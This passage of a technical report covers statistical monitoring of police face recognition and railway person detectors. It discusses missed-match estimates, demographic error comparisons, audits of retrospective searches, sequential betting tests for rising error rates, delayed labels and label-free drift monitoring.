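A low number of false alerts is weak evidence that a system misses few people. Essex Police recorded 61 alerts, of which 60 were correct and one was false. If a system finds a share r of the people sought and raises C correct alerts, it has missed about C × (1 − r) / r. At the laboratory's recognition rate of 89.3%, the Essex cameras would have missed about 7 people on the watchlist. At the 50.7% measured in the Essex field trial, they would have missed about 58. The false alert record is consistent with either rate. Neither number is a firm estimate, because software versions and settings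 may have differed between these deployments and the tests.

Seeded tests tend to overstate the system's accuracy. Volunteers usually have a recent, sharp photo on the watchlist, while a wanted person's may be years old. Volunteers also know where the camera is and have no reason to look away from it. A force can partly correct for this by using older photos of the volunteers and by asking some of them to wear hats, look at their phones or walk in a group.

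Small tests are imprecise as well. The imaginary force's plan calls for 60 walks a month, with a baseline miss rate of 10.7% and a limit of 20%. Suppose the system misses six of the 60. The observed rate of 10% is close to the baseline, but the 95% range is 3.8% to 20.5%, so one month of walks cannot quite exclude a rate above the limit. With 77 misses in a year's 720 walks, the range would narrow to roughly 9% to 13%.

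Those figures assume that every walk is independent. That assumption fails if the same few people do all the walking, because someone with a poor watchlist photo, for example, may be hard to recognise every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of walks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of walks per person and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If six people walk ten times each and ρ is 0.3, the 60 walks are worth only about 16 independent ones. Sixty people walking once each would be worth 60, so the force should recruit more volunteers before it asks each one for more walks.

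### Comparing demographic groups

Western Australia's summary does not break down the nine false alerts by demographic group. Even if it did, nine alerts would rarely be enough to show whether the system treats groups equally.

If one group made up 10% of the faces scanned but accounted for three of the nine false alerts, its false alert rate would be 1 in 46,000, or 4.5 times the rate of 1 in 207,000 for everyone else. If the true rates were equal, each false alert would have a 10% chance of involving someone in the group, and three or more of the nine would do so about 5% of the time. The 95% range for the ratio runs from 0.7 to 21, so the group's true rate could be slightly lower than everyone else's or as much as 21 times as high. A newspaper could accurately report a 4.5-fold disparity while the police accurately reported no statistically significant difference.

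A finding of "no significant difference" therefore offers little reassurance when the counts are small. It is more useful to ask how large a difference the data can exclude. If 200 members of a group have walked past a camera without a false alert, the upper limit on that group's false alert rate is 1.5%, which is 15 times the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 that the British Transport Police normally apply.

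The imaginary force set a limit of 1 false alert per 2,500 passers-by for every group. To show by the rule of three that a group's rate is below this limit, the force needs 7,500 passers-by from that group and no false alerts. A group that makes up 10% of the crowd supplies about 2,000 people per deployment, so four deployments would provide enough people. But at the baseline rate of 1 in 5,700, those 8,000 people would set off 1.4 false alerts on average. A system working exactly as approved would have no false alerts across the four deployments only a quarter of the time.

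The force can address this by collecting more data and allowing some false alerts. In three months, it would scan about 72,000 members of the group and could expect about 13 false alerts if the true rate were at the baseline, or 29 if it were at the limit. If there were 19 or fewer, the force could be 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. A system at the baseline would meet this standard about 97% of the time. This is a good reason to review groups quarterly, although the force should address a serious disparity without waiting for the review.

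The number of people scanned in each group is an estimate. If staff classify 500 faces by hand and put 50 of them in one group, that group's share of the crowd could plausibly be anywhere from about 7.5% to 13%, and its false alert rate is uncertain by a similar proportion. The local census is no substitute, because the people scanned can differ from the local population. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) relays figures on another use of the technology, in which officers photograph someone with a phone and search for the face. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom South Wales officers chose to scan in 2025, but about 7% of the population and 11% of people arrested.

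Even if the software were equally likely to make a mistake on every scan, ethnic minority residents of South Wales would experience about four times as many errors per head as white residents, because officers scanned them more. A police force therefore needs to calculate both errors per scan, to test the software, and errors per resident, to measure the burden on each community.

The rate per alert can mislead when groups differ in how often they appear on the watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people from each of two groups pass a camera, and each group has 10 false alerts. If the first group also has 90 correct alerts and the second has 10, then 10% of alerts are wrong in the first group and 50% in the second, although innocent people in both face almost the same risk. The rate per alert could therefore make a system look fairest to the group that police search for most.

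### Searches of recorded images

Police also use face recognition after a crime. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a probe image, such as a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with a database of known faces. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), which evaluated the algorithm that British police use, explains that two settings determine which faces the software returns, the maximum number of candidates and the threshold a candidate must reach.

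British police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of findings by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. The 74% doesn't measure accuracy, because lowering the match threshold would raise it even if every extra candidate were the wrong person.

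To find out how many matches are right, someone has to investigate each one and record the result. The inspectorate's report of November 2026 found weaknesses at this step. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action.

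Treating a match as proof harms measurement as well as suspects. An investigator who does so never produces an independent label, so the case may be recorded as a success whether or not the software was right. CaraComp adds that police do not always log their searches, which leaves no record to correct.

Inspectors also found that users submitted unsuitable probe images, some blurred and some containing several faces. Poor images make the system less likely to return the right person, and these misses are hard to notice because a failed search looks the same as a search for someone who is not in the database. Database images can also be unsuitable. At Police Scotland, a software fault saved custody photos below the recommended size, and a review found that "a sizeable portion" of them were not searchable, as Computer Weekly reported. The system could not find those people, however good the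 probe image. Police could expose the fault with a seeded test, in which they search with one photo of each person they have photographed in custody twice and count how often the system returns the other.

The inspectorate found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The laboratory's evaluation had measured this difference using the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT, gives the rates as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Even a modest test can detect a gap this large. In 200 searches per group for people not in the database, the software would be expected to return 11 wrong candidates for Black people and most likely none for white people.

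The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* acknowledges the bias but reports that police are confident that training and manual checks protect the public from it. The department reported that police had reissued the guidance and asked the inspectorate to examine the matter. The inspectors found that some investigators skipped the manual checks, which considerably weakens the claim that these safeguards protect the public. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page shows that the inspection was also meant to establish whether the bias had affected anyone. The findings that Bot Mutiny relays describe a risk of wrongful arrest but do not include the number of people affected.

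Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully argued against an earlier measure to reduce the bias, after complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The drop could mean that the system was missing offenders or that it had stopped flagging innocent people. Forces could have found out which by running searches with known answers at both settings and counting the correct and incorrect candidates for each ethnic group.

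## Raising an alarm when outcomes are checked

Suppose a police force tests every week whether its face recognition has got worse, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when performance has not fallen. If the tests are independent and the system never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%, and the force can expect two or three. Staff may well have stopped taking alarms seriously by the third.

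Pooling all the data so far and retesting it as more arrives does not solve this. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of up to 1,000 outcomes with a known average and computed a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had that error rate when computed once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recomputed it after each new outcome, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

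One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, giving each about 0.1%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because tests on overlapping data tend to raise false alarms together. In the same simulations, bounds corrected this way were looser than a bound designed for continuous checking, so they would take longer to detect a real problem.

A sequential test is designed for continuous checking. At the 5% level, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs and however often staff look at it.

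### Comparing live errors with the baseline

For example, a railway uses a person detector to spot people on the tracks. Staff review ten randomly chosen clips a day and record an error if the detector missed someone or reported someone who was not there. Before launch they reviewed 1,000 clips and found 19 errors, so they estimate the source risk at 1.9%.

That estimate could be too low by chance, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use an upper confidence bound on the source risk instead. Here the bound is about 3.0%, with a 2.5% chance that the true figure is higher. The railway then adds the excess it will tolerate, say one percentage point, and sets the alarm line at 4%.

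The live side of the comparison is the running risk, the average of the error probabilities of all the cases so far. After each checked case, the software computes a lower confidence bound on it. This bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being too high. The alarm rule is

L_t > U_S + ε_tol

where L_t is the lower bound after t cases, U_S the upper bound on the source risk and ε_tol the tolerated excess. If the running risk has never passed the tolerated level, a false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong. The chance of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

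The choice of bound matters a lot when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook formula for any loss between 0 and 1, would put the upper bound on the source risk at 6.2% and the alarm line at 7.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that account for how much the losses vary, and these are much tighter here.

The test assumes that losses have a fixed maximum and that cases are independent. It allows the error rate to drift and needs no theory of what has changed, but it does need labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends it to settings with few labels, and *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to settings with none.

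### Why test for harm

Many monitoring tools raise an alarm when the inputs change at all. For an outdoor camera, that would mean an alarm every evening. A change in the inputs is also a poor guide to whether errors have risen. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, compared how a model for census income data performed in California and elsewhere. The average inputs in Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington DC and 27.8% in South Dakota.

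People are not good at guessing which changes do harm either. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50 and tested for a 10-point rise in errors. Only one distortion, moving the digit within the frame, consistently set off the alarm, although it looks like the mildest. They got the same result with five retrained networks. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs of objects. The model here gave a set of possible answers, and they counted an error when the set left out the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated five points.

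On simulated data, they also tried a method that checks for any departure from a stable stream. It behaved much the same during slow harmless and slow harmful drifts, so staff could not have used it to decide whether to act. All these changes were artificial, and every case had a label. The experiments show that the test can separate harmful from harmless changes, but they give little idea of how often either kind occurs on a street.

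### Testing by betting

Testing by betting is a simple way to build a sequential test. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use it to monitor a deployed model. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the system makes more errors than it should. After each checked case, the gambler's wealth W changes by this rule:

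W_new = W_old × (1 + λ(Z − m))

Z is 1 if the case was an error and 0 if it was correct, m is the tolerated error rate, and λ (lambda) is the size of the bet. The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm. If α is 0.05, the threshold is 20.

The railway tolerates an error rate of 4%, so m is 0.04. If it sets λ to 1.5625, each error multiplies wealth by 2.5 and each correct case multiplies it by 0.9375. Ten correct cases in a row reduce wealth from 1 to 0.52, and an error then raises it to 1.31. If 9 of the first 90 cases are errors, wealth is 20.5 and the alarm goes off. With 4 errors in 90, which is close to the tolerated rate, wealth is only 0.15.

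To see why false alarms are rare, suppose the true error rate is exactly 4%. The average multiplier is then 0.04 × 2.5 + 0.96 × 0.9375 = 1. The bet is fair, so the gambler's average wealth stays at 1 however long the game lasts. Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, average wealth would be more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game where wealth never goes below zero. If the true error rate is below 4%, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller still. This result is Ville's inequality.

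The argument has three conditions. λ must lie between 0 and 1/m (25 here), or wealth could become negative. While the system is sound, the chance of an error in each case, given everything that happened before, must be at most m. Staff must fix both the bet and the limit before they see the outcome. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, simulated a monitor that set its limit after the outcome was known, and it raised false alarms in 15% of runs instead of the permitted 5%.

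Betting also produces the kind of confidence bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas need. The software plays the same game against every possible error rate at once and rules out each rate at which the gambler's wealth has reached the alarm level. The lowest remaining rate is the lower bound. This method assumes a constant error rate, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound when the rate drifts. Here the railway sets m from an estimated baseline, so it should add the 2.5% chance that the baseline bound is wrong to the 5% for the bet.

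### Choosing the bet

If the error rate rises to q, the fixed bet that makes wealth grow fastest is (q − m) / (m(1 − m)). This gives the 1.5625 used above for a rise to 10%, and about 0.52 for a rise to 6%.

The railway doesn't know q in advance, and betting too much is worse than betting too little. If it bets 1.5625 and the error rate rises only to 6%, wealth tends to shrink because the rare gains don't make up for the frequent small losses, and the alarm may never come. If it bets 0.52 and the rate rises to 10%, the alarm still comes, but after roughly 140 cases instead of 90. So a railway using one fixed bet should choose it for the smallest rise worth catching.

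Timans and colleagues base the bet on past results. Their formula subtracts the tolerated rate from the average loss so far, then divides the difference by the variance plus the square of that difference. They bet nothing if the average is below the tolerated rate, and cap the bet at half the permitted maximum. The formula is an approximation, and a cautious one when errors are rare. Even if the software were given the current rate of 10%, it would bet only 0.64 and need about 120 cases to raise an alarm.

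### How long detection takes

The detection delay is the time between a harmful rise and the alarm. With the best fixed bet, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by this amount per checked case:

D = q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m))

It has to grow from 0 to ln(1/α), which takes about ln(1/α) / D cases. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 3.0. If the railway's error rate rises from the tolerated 4% to 10%, D is 0.0335 and the delay is roughly 90 cases. If it rises only to 6%, D is 0.0045 and the delay is roughly 660 cases.

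The table applies the formula to the railway and to two rows of the imaginary police force's monitoring plan, which has 60 volunteer walks and 12 deployments a month. The calculations assume that the test starts when the rate changes.

| Error | Limit | Rate after the rise | Cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong about a clip | 4% | 10% | 90 | 9 days |
| Detector wrong about a clip | 4% | 6% | 660 | 66 days |
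| Volunteer missed | 20% | 49.3%, as in the Essex trial | 14 | 1 week |
| Volunteer missed | 20% | 25% | 410 | 7 months |
| False alert about a passer-by | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | under 1 deployment |
| False alert about a passer-by | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,000 | 259,000 | 13 deployments |

The volunteer walks would expose a collapse like the one in Essex within about a week, but a rise to 25% could go unnoticed for more than half a year. For small rises, halving the excess over the limit roughly quadruples the delay. Making the test stricter adds much less delay. If the railway allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, it would need about 137 cases instead of 90 to detect a rise to 10%.

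These delays are rough averages. In the 90-case example, the standard deviation is about 80 cases, so going 100 cases without an alarm does not prove that the rate is still below 10%.

A better test would not be much faster. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower limit on the delay of any detector that keeps false alarms rare, and they construct a detector that reaches this limit as false alarms become very rare. The limit has the same form, the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm divided by D. A railway that finds 660 cases too slow therefore has to check more clips per day or accept a larger rise.

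### Delays in experiments

Timans and colleagues measured alarm delays in three experiments, tolerating a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of a false alarm. In the first, a model flagged images unlike those it was trained on, and the researchers raised the share of such images by five percentage points every 200 steps. They tested about 100 settings of the model's threshold, with 50 runs each. With one image per step, the betting test raised its alarm an average of 563 steps after the true error rate passed 10%.

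Simply watching the average error so far and acting when it passed 10% was quicker, at 408 steps. The comparison looks different when both methods use only the last 50 images. The simple average then took 77 steps and the betting test 349, but at 71% of the threshold settings the simple average raised false alarms in more than the permitted 10% of runs. The betting test raised none. (No false alarms in 50 runs puts the true rate below about 6%, by the rule of three.)

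Without a window, increasing the batch from one image per step to ten cut the betting test's delay from 563 steps to 441 but raised the number of images checked from 563 to 4,410. A police force that pays for each label would therefore spend more with the larger batch.

The other two experiments used changes that happened naturally. A classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 was then run on images from the next five years, and the betting test took an average of 239 steps to raise an alarm with a one-year window. On records of a ship's gas turbine as it wore out, the test took an average of 1,416 steps with the full history and 394 with a 50-step window. In all three experiments, the true answer arrived right after each prediction, which few camera operators can arrange.

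### Late labels

Late labels delay alarms. If staff take three weeks to review a clip, the railway's nine-day delay becomes a month. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a detector that raised an alarm soon after performance fell when labels were immediate, but never raised one when labels came a month late. That month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so the result was almost guaranteed. Still, anyone whose labels come from court cases could face the same problem.

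A worse problem arises when errors and correct cases take different times to label. Suppose the railway's staff report errors immediately but file the correct clips at the end of the month. Out of 100 clips, 4 are errors, exactly the tolerated rate. The software receives those 4 first, wealth rises to 2.5^4 = 39, and the alarm goes off. Wealth would typically have stayed far below 20 if the labels had arrived in the order of filming. The opposite pattern, where disputed cases are settled last, would hide a real rise in the error rate. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a related difficulty in experiments, where a treatment can affect which outcomes arrive by a given date.

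Dubey and Huo prove that the false-alarm guarantee still holds when labels arrive late if the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the cases are independent and staff fix each bet before the next batch of labels arrives. If the railway can't be sure of that, it can process the clips in the order they were filmed and wait for any missing label, which makes the alarm slower but preserves the guarantee.

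### Checking only the alerts

Police usually check only the alerts. Whether that is enough depends on the error they want to track. It is enough for tracking false alerts per passer-by, because someone who did not set off an alert cannot have set off a false one. The software can record a 0 for each of those people without anyone checking.

This method fails badly for misses when staff check only alerts. If fog makes the railway's detector miss 40% of the people on the tracks, but every alert it still raises is correct, staff see no errors, and the gambler's wealth falls just as the system becomes dangerous. For this reason, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes random audits from checks that depend on the model's decisions. A random audit gives a fair sample of all cases.

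The railway can still check alerts more often than other clips, as long as it chooses the probability of checking each in advance and weights errors by the inverse of that probability. If it checks every alert and one in 100 of the other clips, each error it finds in the other clips counts as 100.

Checking a small random share of clips takes longer. If the railway checks 1% of clips, it has to film 9,000 to get 90 checked cases. It could shorten the delay by checking 1% in normal times and every clip once errors start to appear. Cao also proves that if past labels alone determine which clips to check, the worst-case delay is at least about 90 clips, the number of cases needed as evidence, plus 1/b, where b is the share normally checked. With b at 1%, that is about 190 clips. This figure is only a guide because the result is for very strict false-alarm limits, and it is not known whether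 any rule can achieve it.

### Counting the same error many times

A camera that records 25 frames a second films a person crossing the tracks for several seconds. If the detector misses that person and the software treats every frame as a separate case, four frames are enough to raise wealth from 1 to 39, so one missed person would set off the alarm within a sixth of a second.

Podkopaev and Ramdas rule this out by assuming independence. Timans and colleagues do not assume independence, but frames also violate their test's assumption that the chance of an error is at most m given everything that happened before. After a missed frame, the chance of missing the next one may be 90%, even if only 4% of all frames are wrong.

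The remedy is to count one case per person or per incident. For face recognition, the force should also treat repeated alerts about the same commuter as one case, and if it does, it should measure its baseline the same way.

### When a good record hides a recent rise

Suppose the railway's error rate is 2% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 10%. The average over all cases takes another 333 cases to reach the 4% limit. If the jump came after 10,000 cases at 2%, it would take another 3,333, or about 11 months at ten clips a day. A test of the running risk cannot correctly raise an alarm before then, because the average it tests is still within the limit.

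The betting test concerns the current error rate, but a long good record slows it down too. A gambler who bet 1.5625 throughout the first 1,000 cases would have almost nothing left and would need about 1,400 more cases to reach 20. The adaptive bet avoids those losses by staying at or near zero while errors are few. But if it is based on the average error rate over the whole history, it also responds slowly, because it stays near zero until that average passes 4%.

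A sliding window, such as the last 50 cases, fixes this. The railway can use the window to choose its bets without affecting the lifetime guarantee. But if the window also removes old cases from the wealth, as a true restart would, the guarantee no longer holds, because an endless series of windows will eventually produce a false alarm.

The railway could also divide the starting money among 12 gamblers, giving each one twelfth of a unit. One would start betting each month, and the railway would raise the alarm when their combined wealth reached 20. The chance of a false alarm during the year is still at most 5%. If the error rate jumps to 10% at the start of October, October's gambler has to multiply its stake by at most 240, which takes about 165 cases. Dubey and Huo use a more refined version of this method to monitor question-answering software. In simulations where the error rate rose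 after 50,000 good cases, their version detected the rise 99.8% of the time. Two schemes that restarted the test at every software update, using a share of the error budget each time, detected it 27% and 91% of the time.

The railway could also give up the lifetime guarantee and control the average time between false alarms. In the simplest version, the gambler's wealth is reset to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1, so old successes no longer count against a new alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) shows that, with an alarm level of A, such a test takes at least A cases on average to raise a false alarm. A level of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 cases, or two days. With a level of 5,000, the railway could expect a false alarm no more than once in 500 days, and the test would take about 250 cases to detect a rise to 10%. This suits a system that will run for many years,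 since a manager may find one false alarm every year or two easier to accept than a test that detects problems more slowly the longer it runs.

A supplier may also be tempted to start afresh after each software update. If it measures a new baseline for each of 100 versions, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the chance that at least one baseline is wrong is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo instead divide a single 5% chance of error among all the versions. With 0.05% for each, the chance that at least one is wrong falls to 4.9%, but every baseline then needs a wider margin or more checked cases.

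## Watching when outcomes are unknown

A railway camera that records around the clock produces 8,640 ten-second clips a day. If staff check ten of them, they have a true label for about one clip in 860. Software can still measure the picture sharpness of the unchecked clips, for example, or estimate the model's error rate on them. The more directly a measurement reflects the error rate, the more assumptions it requires about how the model fails.

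### Camera health

Checks on the image itself require almost no assumptions about the model. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a check that tracks a frame's average brightness and its texture, meaning how much neighbouring pixels differ. Covering the lens usually reduces texture, so the software raises an alarm if texture falls below 45% of its recent level while brightness shifts by a moderate amount. It never adds frames that set off an alarm to the comparison set, so images from a lens that stays covered don't gradually become the baseline.

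In tests on 80 short sequences for each simulated condition, the detector flagged 94% of covered lenses, 10% of harmless lighting changes and 4% of untouched sequences. It flagged only 3 of the 80 sequences in which the camera had moved, because moving a camera doesn't necessarily change brightness or texture. Matching landmarks between frames caught every moved camera in the sample, but also flagged half of the normal clips.

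The results were much worse on 4.5 million frames of public video with a wider range of tampering. The software flagged under 3% of the tampered frames and 4% to 5% of the normal ones. Only 22 of the 576 tampering events were of the kinds it was designed to catch. On a separate set of untampered recordings, it raised no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.33 an hour, or about eight a day for each camera.

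Settings also fail to carry over between cameras. Ma and colleagues trained a neural network on one camera's footage. On later days from that camera, it caught 89% of tampered frames and falsely flagged 5% of normal ones. On a second camera, no setting that kept false alarms to 5% caught any tampered frames. An installer therefore has to set and test these checks for each camera.

Face recognition also needs a check on the quality of the face images. *Boosting Unconstrained Face Recognition with Auxiliary Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that when false matches must be very rare, the match threshold depends mainly on low-quality images of different people. A rise in blurred faces could therefore increase false alerts as well as misses. At each deployment, a force could log the share of faces with fewer than 64 pixels between the eyes. A normal share would not prove that the system works, because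 sharp images of a different crowd can still produce more errors.

### Match scores

The matcher gives every passer-by, including the thousands who set off no alert, a score for their closest match on the watchlist. By the National Physical Laboratory's estimates, a deployment that scans 20,000 people would produce about 24 false matches above a score of 45, but only three or four above the alert threshold of 55. Counting matches above 45 would therefore give the force about seven times as much data.

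If both rates doubled, the number of faces scoring above 45 would rise from 24 to 48, which would almost never happen by chance. False alerts would rise from 3.5 to 7, which would happen by chance in about one deployment in 15. To watch for such a change, the force only has to keep the number of faces in each score band, not the faces themselves.

But scores can also rise because the watchlist has grown, an update has changed the scale, or more wanted people have walked past. Misses are also hard to detect from scores. If ten wanted people walk by in a crowd of 100,000 and their scores fall to just above 50, they are hard to tell apart from the roughly 53 other people who score that high by chance.

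Statistical methods can sometimes estimate a system's accuracy without labelling every result. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) fitted two overlapping curves to a pedestrian detector's scores, one for people and one for background, and estimated the detector's performance from only ten labels. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) estimated which pairs of pictures showed the same person, and its error curves for a commercial service came close to those from hand labelling. The curve-fitting method works only if the scores follow the assumed shapes. It suits a pedestrian detector, whose footage contains many people, much better than a watchlist search in which one person in 10,000 is wanted.

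### Tests for changed inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of images could plausibly have come from the same population. For one feature, such as brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each set that falls below each possible value and finds the largest gap. For many features at once, maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are between the two sets.

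With large samples, these tests flag trivial differences. For two deployments of 20,000 faces each, a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, which a cloudy afternoon could easily produce, is enough to trigger an alarm at the 5% level. But one attacker among 20,000 people changes no share by more than 0.005 percentage points. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated a set of earlier experiments on altered images and found that adversarial examples were the hardest kind of change to detect when they made up a small part of the sample.

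*USAD* (2026) tested whether software could tell an attack from an ordinary change. One of its statistics flagged every batch of images attacked with a perturbation budget of 4, and wrongly flagged 7.77% of batches from a new, untampered set of similar photographs. This is encouraging for detecting attacks that alter a whole video stream. The experiment did not test attacks that affect only a few images in a batch, as a person with a printed patch would.

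Even a large change in the inputs may not reduce a model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that the loss of accuracy depends only on how many cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes, and unlabeled inputs don't reveal where that region is. When a set of celebrity photographs changed in harmless ways, the paper's main statistic avoided a false alarm only 42% of the time. Requiring a second statistic to agree before raising an alarm increased this to 97%. Because this requirement can only remove alarms, it may also remove some true ones.

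How well a detector copes with a change of season depends as much on the model as on the change. *Towards Automatic Model Specialization for Edge Video Analytics* (2021) argues that with a fixed camera, a large enough model trained on images from the whole day will not drift as day turns to night, even though the images change completely. By the same reasoning, a detector trained on all four seasons should cope with the first snow. But *Seasons in Drift*, which followed one thermal surveillance camera for eight months, found that several algorithms' performance correlated with temperature, humidity, time of day and activity in the scene.

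Slower changes also affect accuracy. In *Constellation Dataset* (2024), detectors trained on 2023 footage of a city intersection did significantly better on 2023 tests than detectors trained on footage from 2019 and 2020. Operators should therefore compare January with the previous January, at the same hours, as well as with December. They should also report errors by month, as the *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (2026) did, because errors can be high in winter even when the yearly average is low.

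### Estimating errors from confidence

Most models attach a confidence to each output. If a person detector reports 1,000 boxes with an average confidence of 95%, about 50 of them should be wrong. This estimate is reliable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that outputs with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. A model that is calibrated in clear weather may not be in fog. The estimate also leaves out people the detector misses, since they have no box and so no confidence, and the average can stay at 95% while misses increase.

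*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two methods. One trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. The other adapts to mild changes and is meant to identify the kind of harmful change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) derives conditions under which a test needs fewer cases to detect a more damaging change. All these methods depend on some link between errors and what software can measure. An unfamiliar change may break that link, but a few true labels make the estimate much more reliable.

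### Correcting machine labels with a few true ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses a second model to label footage that nobody has checked, then corrects those labels using a small sample that staff have checked. Zhang and colleagues estimate the error rate as

R = ηM_u + T − ηM_c

M_u and M_c are the error rates on the unchecked and checked clips, according to the machine labels. T is the error rate staff found on the checked clips. The weight η (eta) sets how much the formula relies on the machine labels. When η is zero, the formula uses only the true labels.

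Suppose a larger model labels 1,500 of the railway's clips and disagrees with the detector on 12% of them. Staff check 100 other clips and find the detector wrong on 7%, while the larger model disagrees with it on 10%. The larger model's labels therefore overstate the error rate by three points, and with η at 1 the corrected estimate is 12 + 7 − 10 = 9%.

The correction is right on average no matter how inaccurate the second model is, as long as the checked and unchecked clips are random samples from the same period. Staff must also set η from earlier data. They can then use the corrected estimates in the railway's sequential test, and the limit on false alarms still holds.

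A good second model makes the estimate less variable. With 15 unchecked clips for every checked one and the best choice of η, a correlation of 0.8 between machine-labelled and true errors makes each true label as informative as about 2.5 true labels used alone, but a correlation of 0.5 brings this down to 1.3. The test loses some of this gain because it has to allow for corrected estimates below 0 or above 1. If the second model is weak, using the true labels alone can be faster.

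Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small photographs to which they gradually added noise. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled images, and a much deeper network supplied the machine labels. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method without true labels raised no alarm during the test. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a monitor that could shut down a system.

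At ten true labels a day, that improvement would cut the railway's delay from 20 days to 16, which is useful but modest. The gain depended on the second model. In a test on a question-answering system, errors passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 450 with the best labelling model and at step 509 with the weakest.

The correction also requires accurate labels. If fog hides someone from the camera, staff watching the recording may miss the person just as the detector did, and the correction will be wrong. The railway needs staged walks or a second sensor to find such cases. For a watchlist, random checks would almost never include a wanted person, so volunteers remain the better way to measure misses.

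### Monitoring a model that changes itself

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its own parameters to the footage it receives, without labels. This can help a detector cope with a new camera or season, but it can also ruin the model. The model's confidence is a poor indicator of this damage because some methods work by making the model more confident.

Schirmer and colleagues monitor such models without any live labels. They flag each case whose uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the highest probability the model gives to any answer, exceeds a cut-off. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, their lower bound is

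live error rate ≥ F_live − C_base

F_live is the share of live cases flagged, and C_base is the share of baseline cases that were flagged but correct. If 3% of cases before launch were flagged but correct, and the software now flags 15%, at least 12% of live cases should be wrong. The actual test also allows for sampling error.

The bound assumes that the share of live cases that are flagged but correct does not exceed C_base plus the share that are wrong but not flagged. Dusk could break this assumption by lowering the model's confidence without causing errors. Suppose 12% of live cases are flagged but correct, 3% are flagged and wrong, and 2% are wrong but not flagged. The true error rate is 5%, but the formula gives at least 12%. Nobody can check the assumption without live labels.

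Each time the model changes, the software runs it on the same 1,000 labelled baseline examples and chooses a new cut-off. Using 100 examples instead made little difference, apart from a slight delay when conditions changed gradually.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with several adaptation methods, allowing a five-point rise in errors and a 20% chance of a false alarm. When they added severe noise to photographs, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps with every method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm on unchanged photographs or on satellite images where errors rose but stayed within the limit. They also made one model adapt so fast that it gave the same answer for every image, and the monitor detected the collapse soon afterwards.

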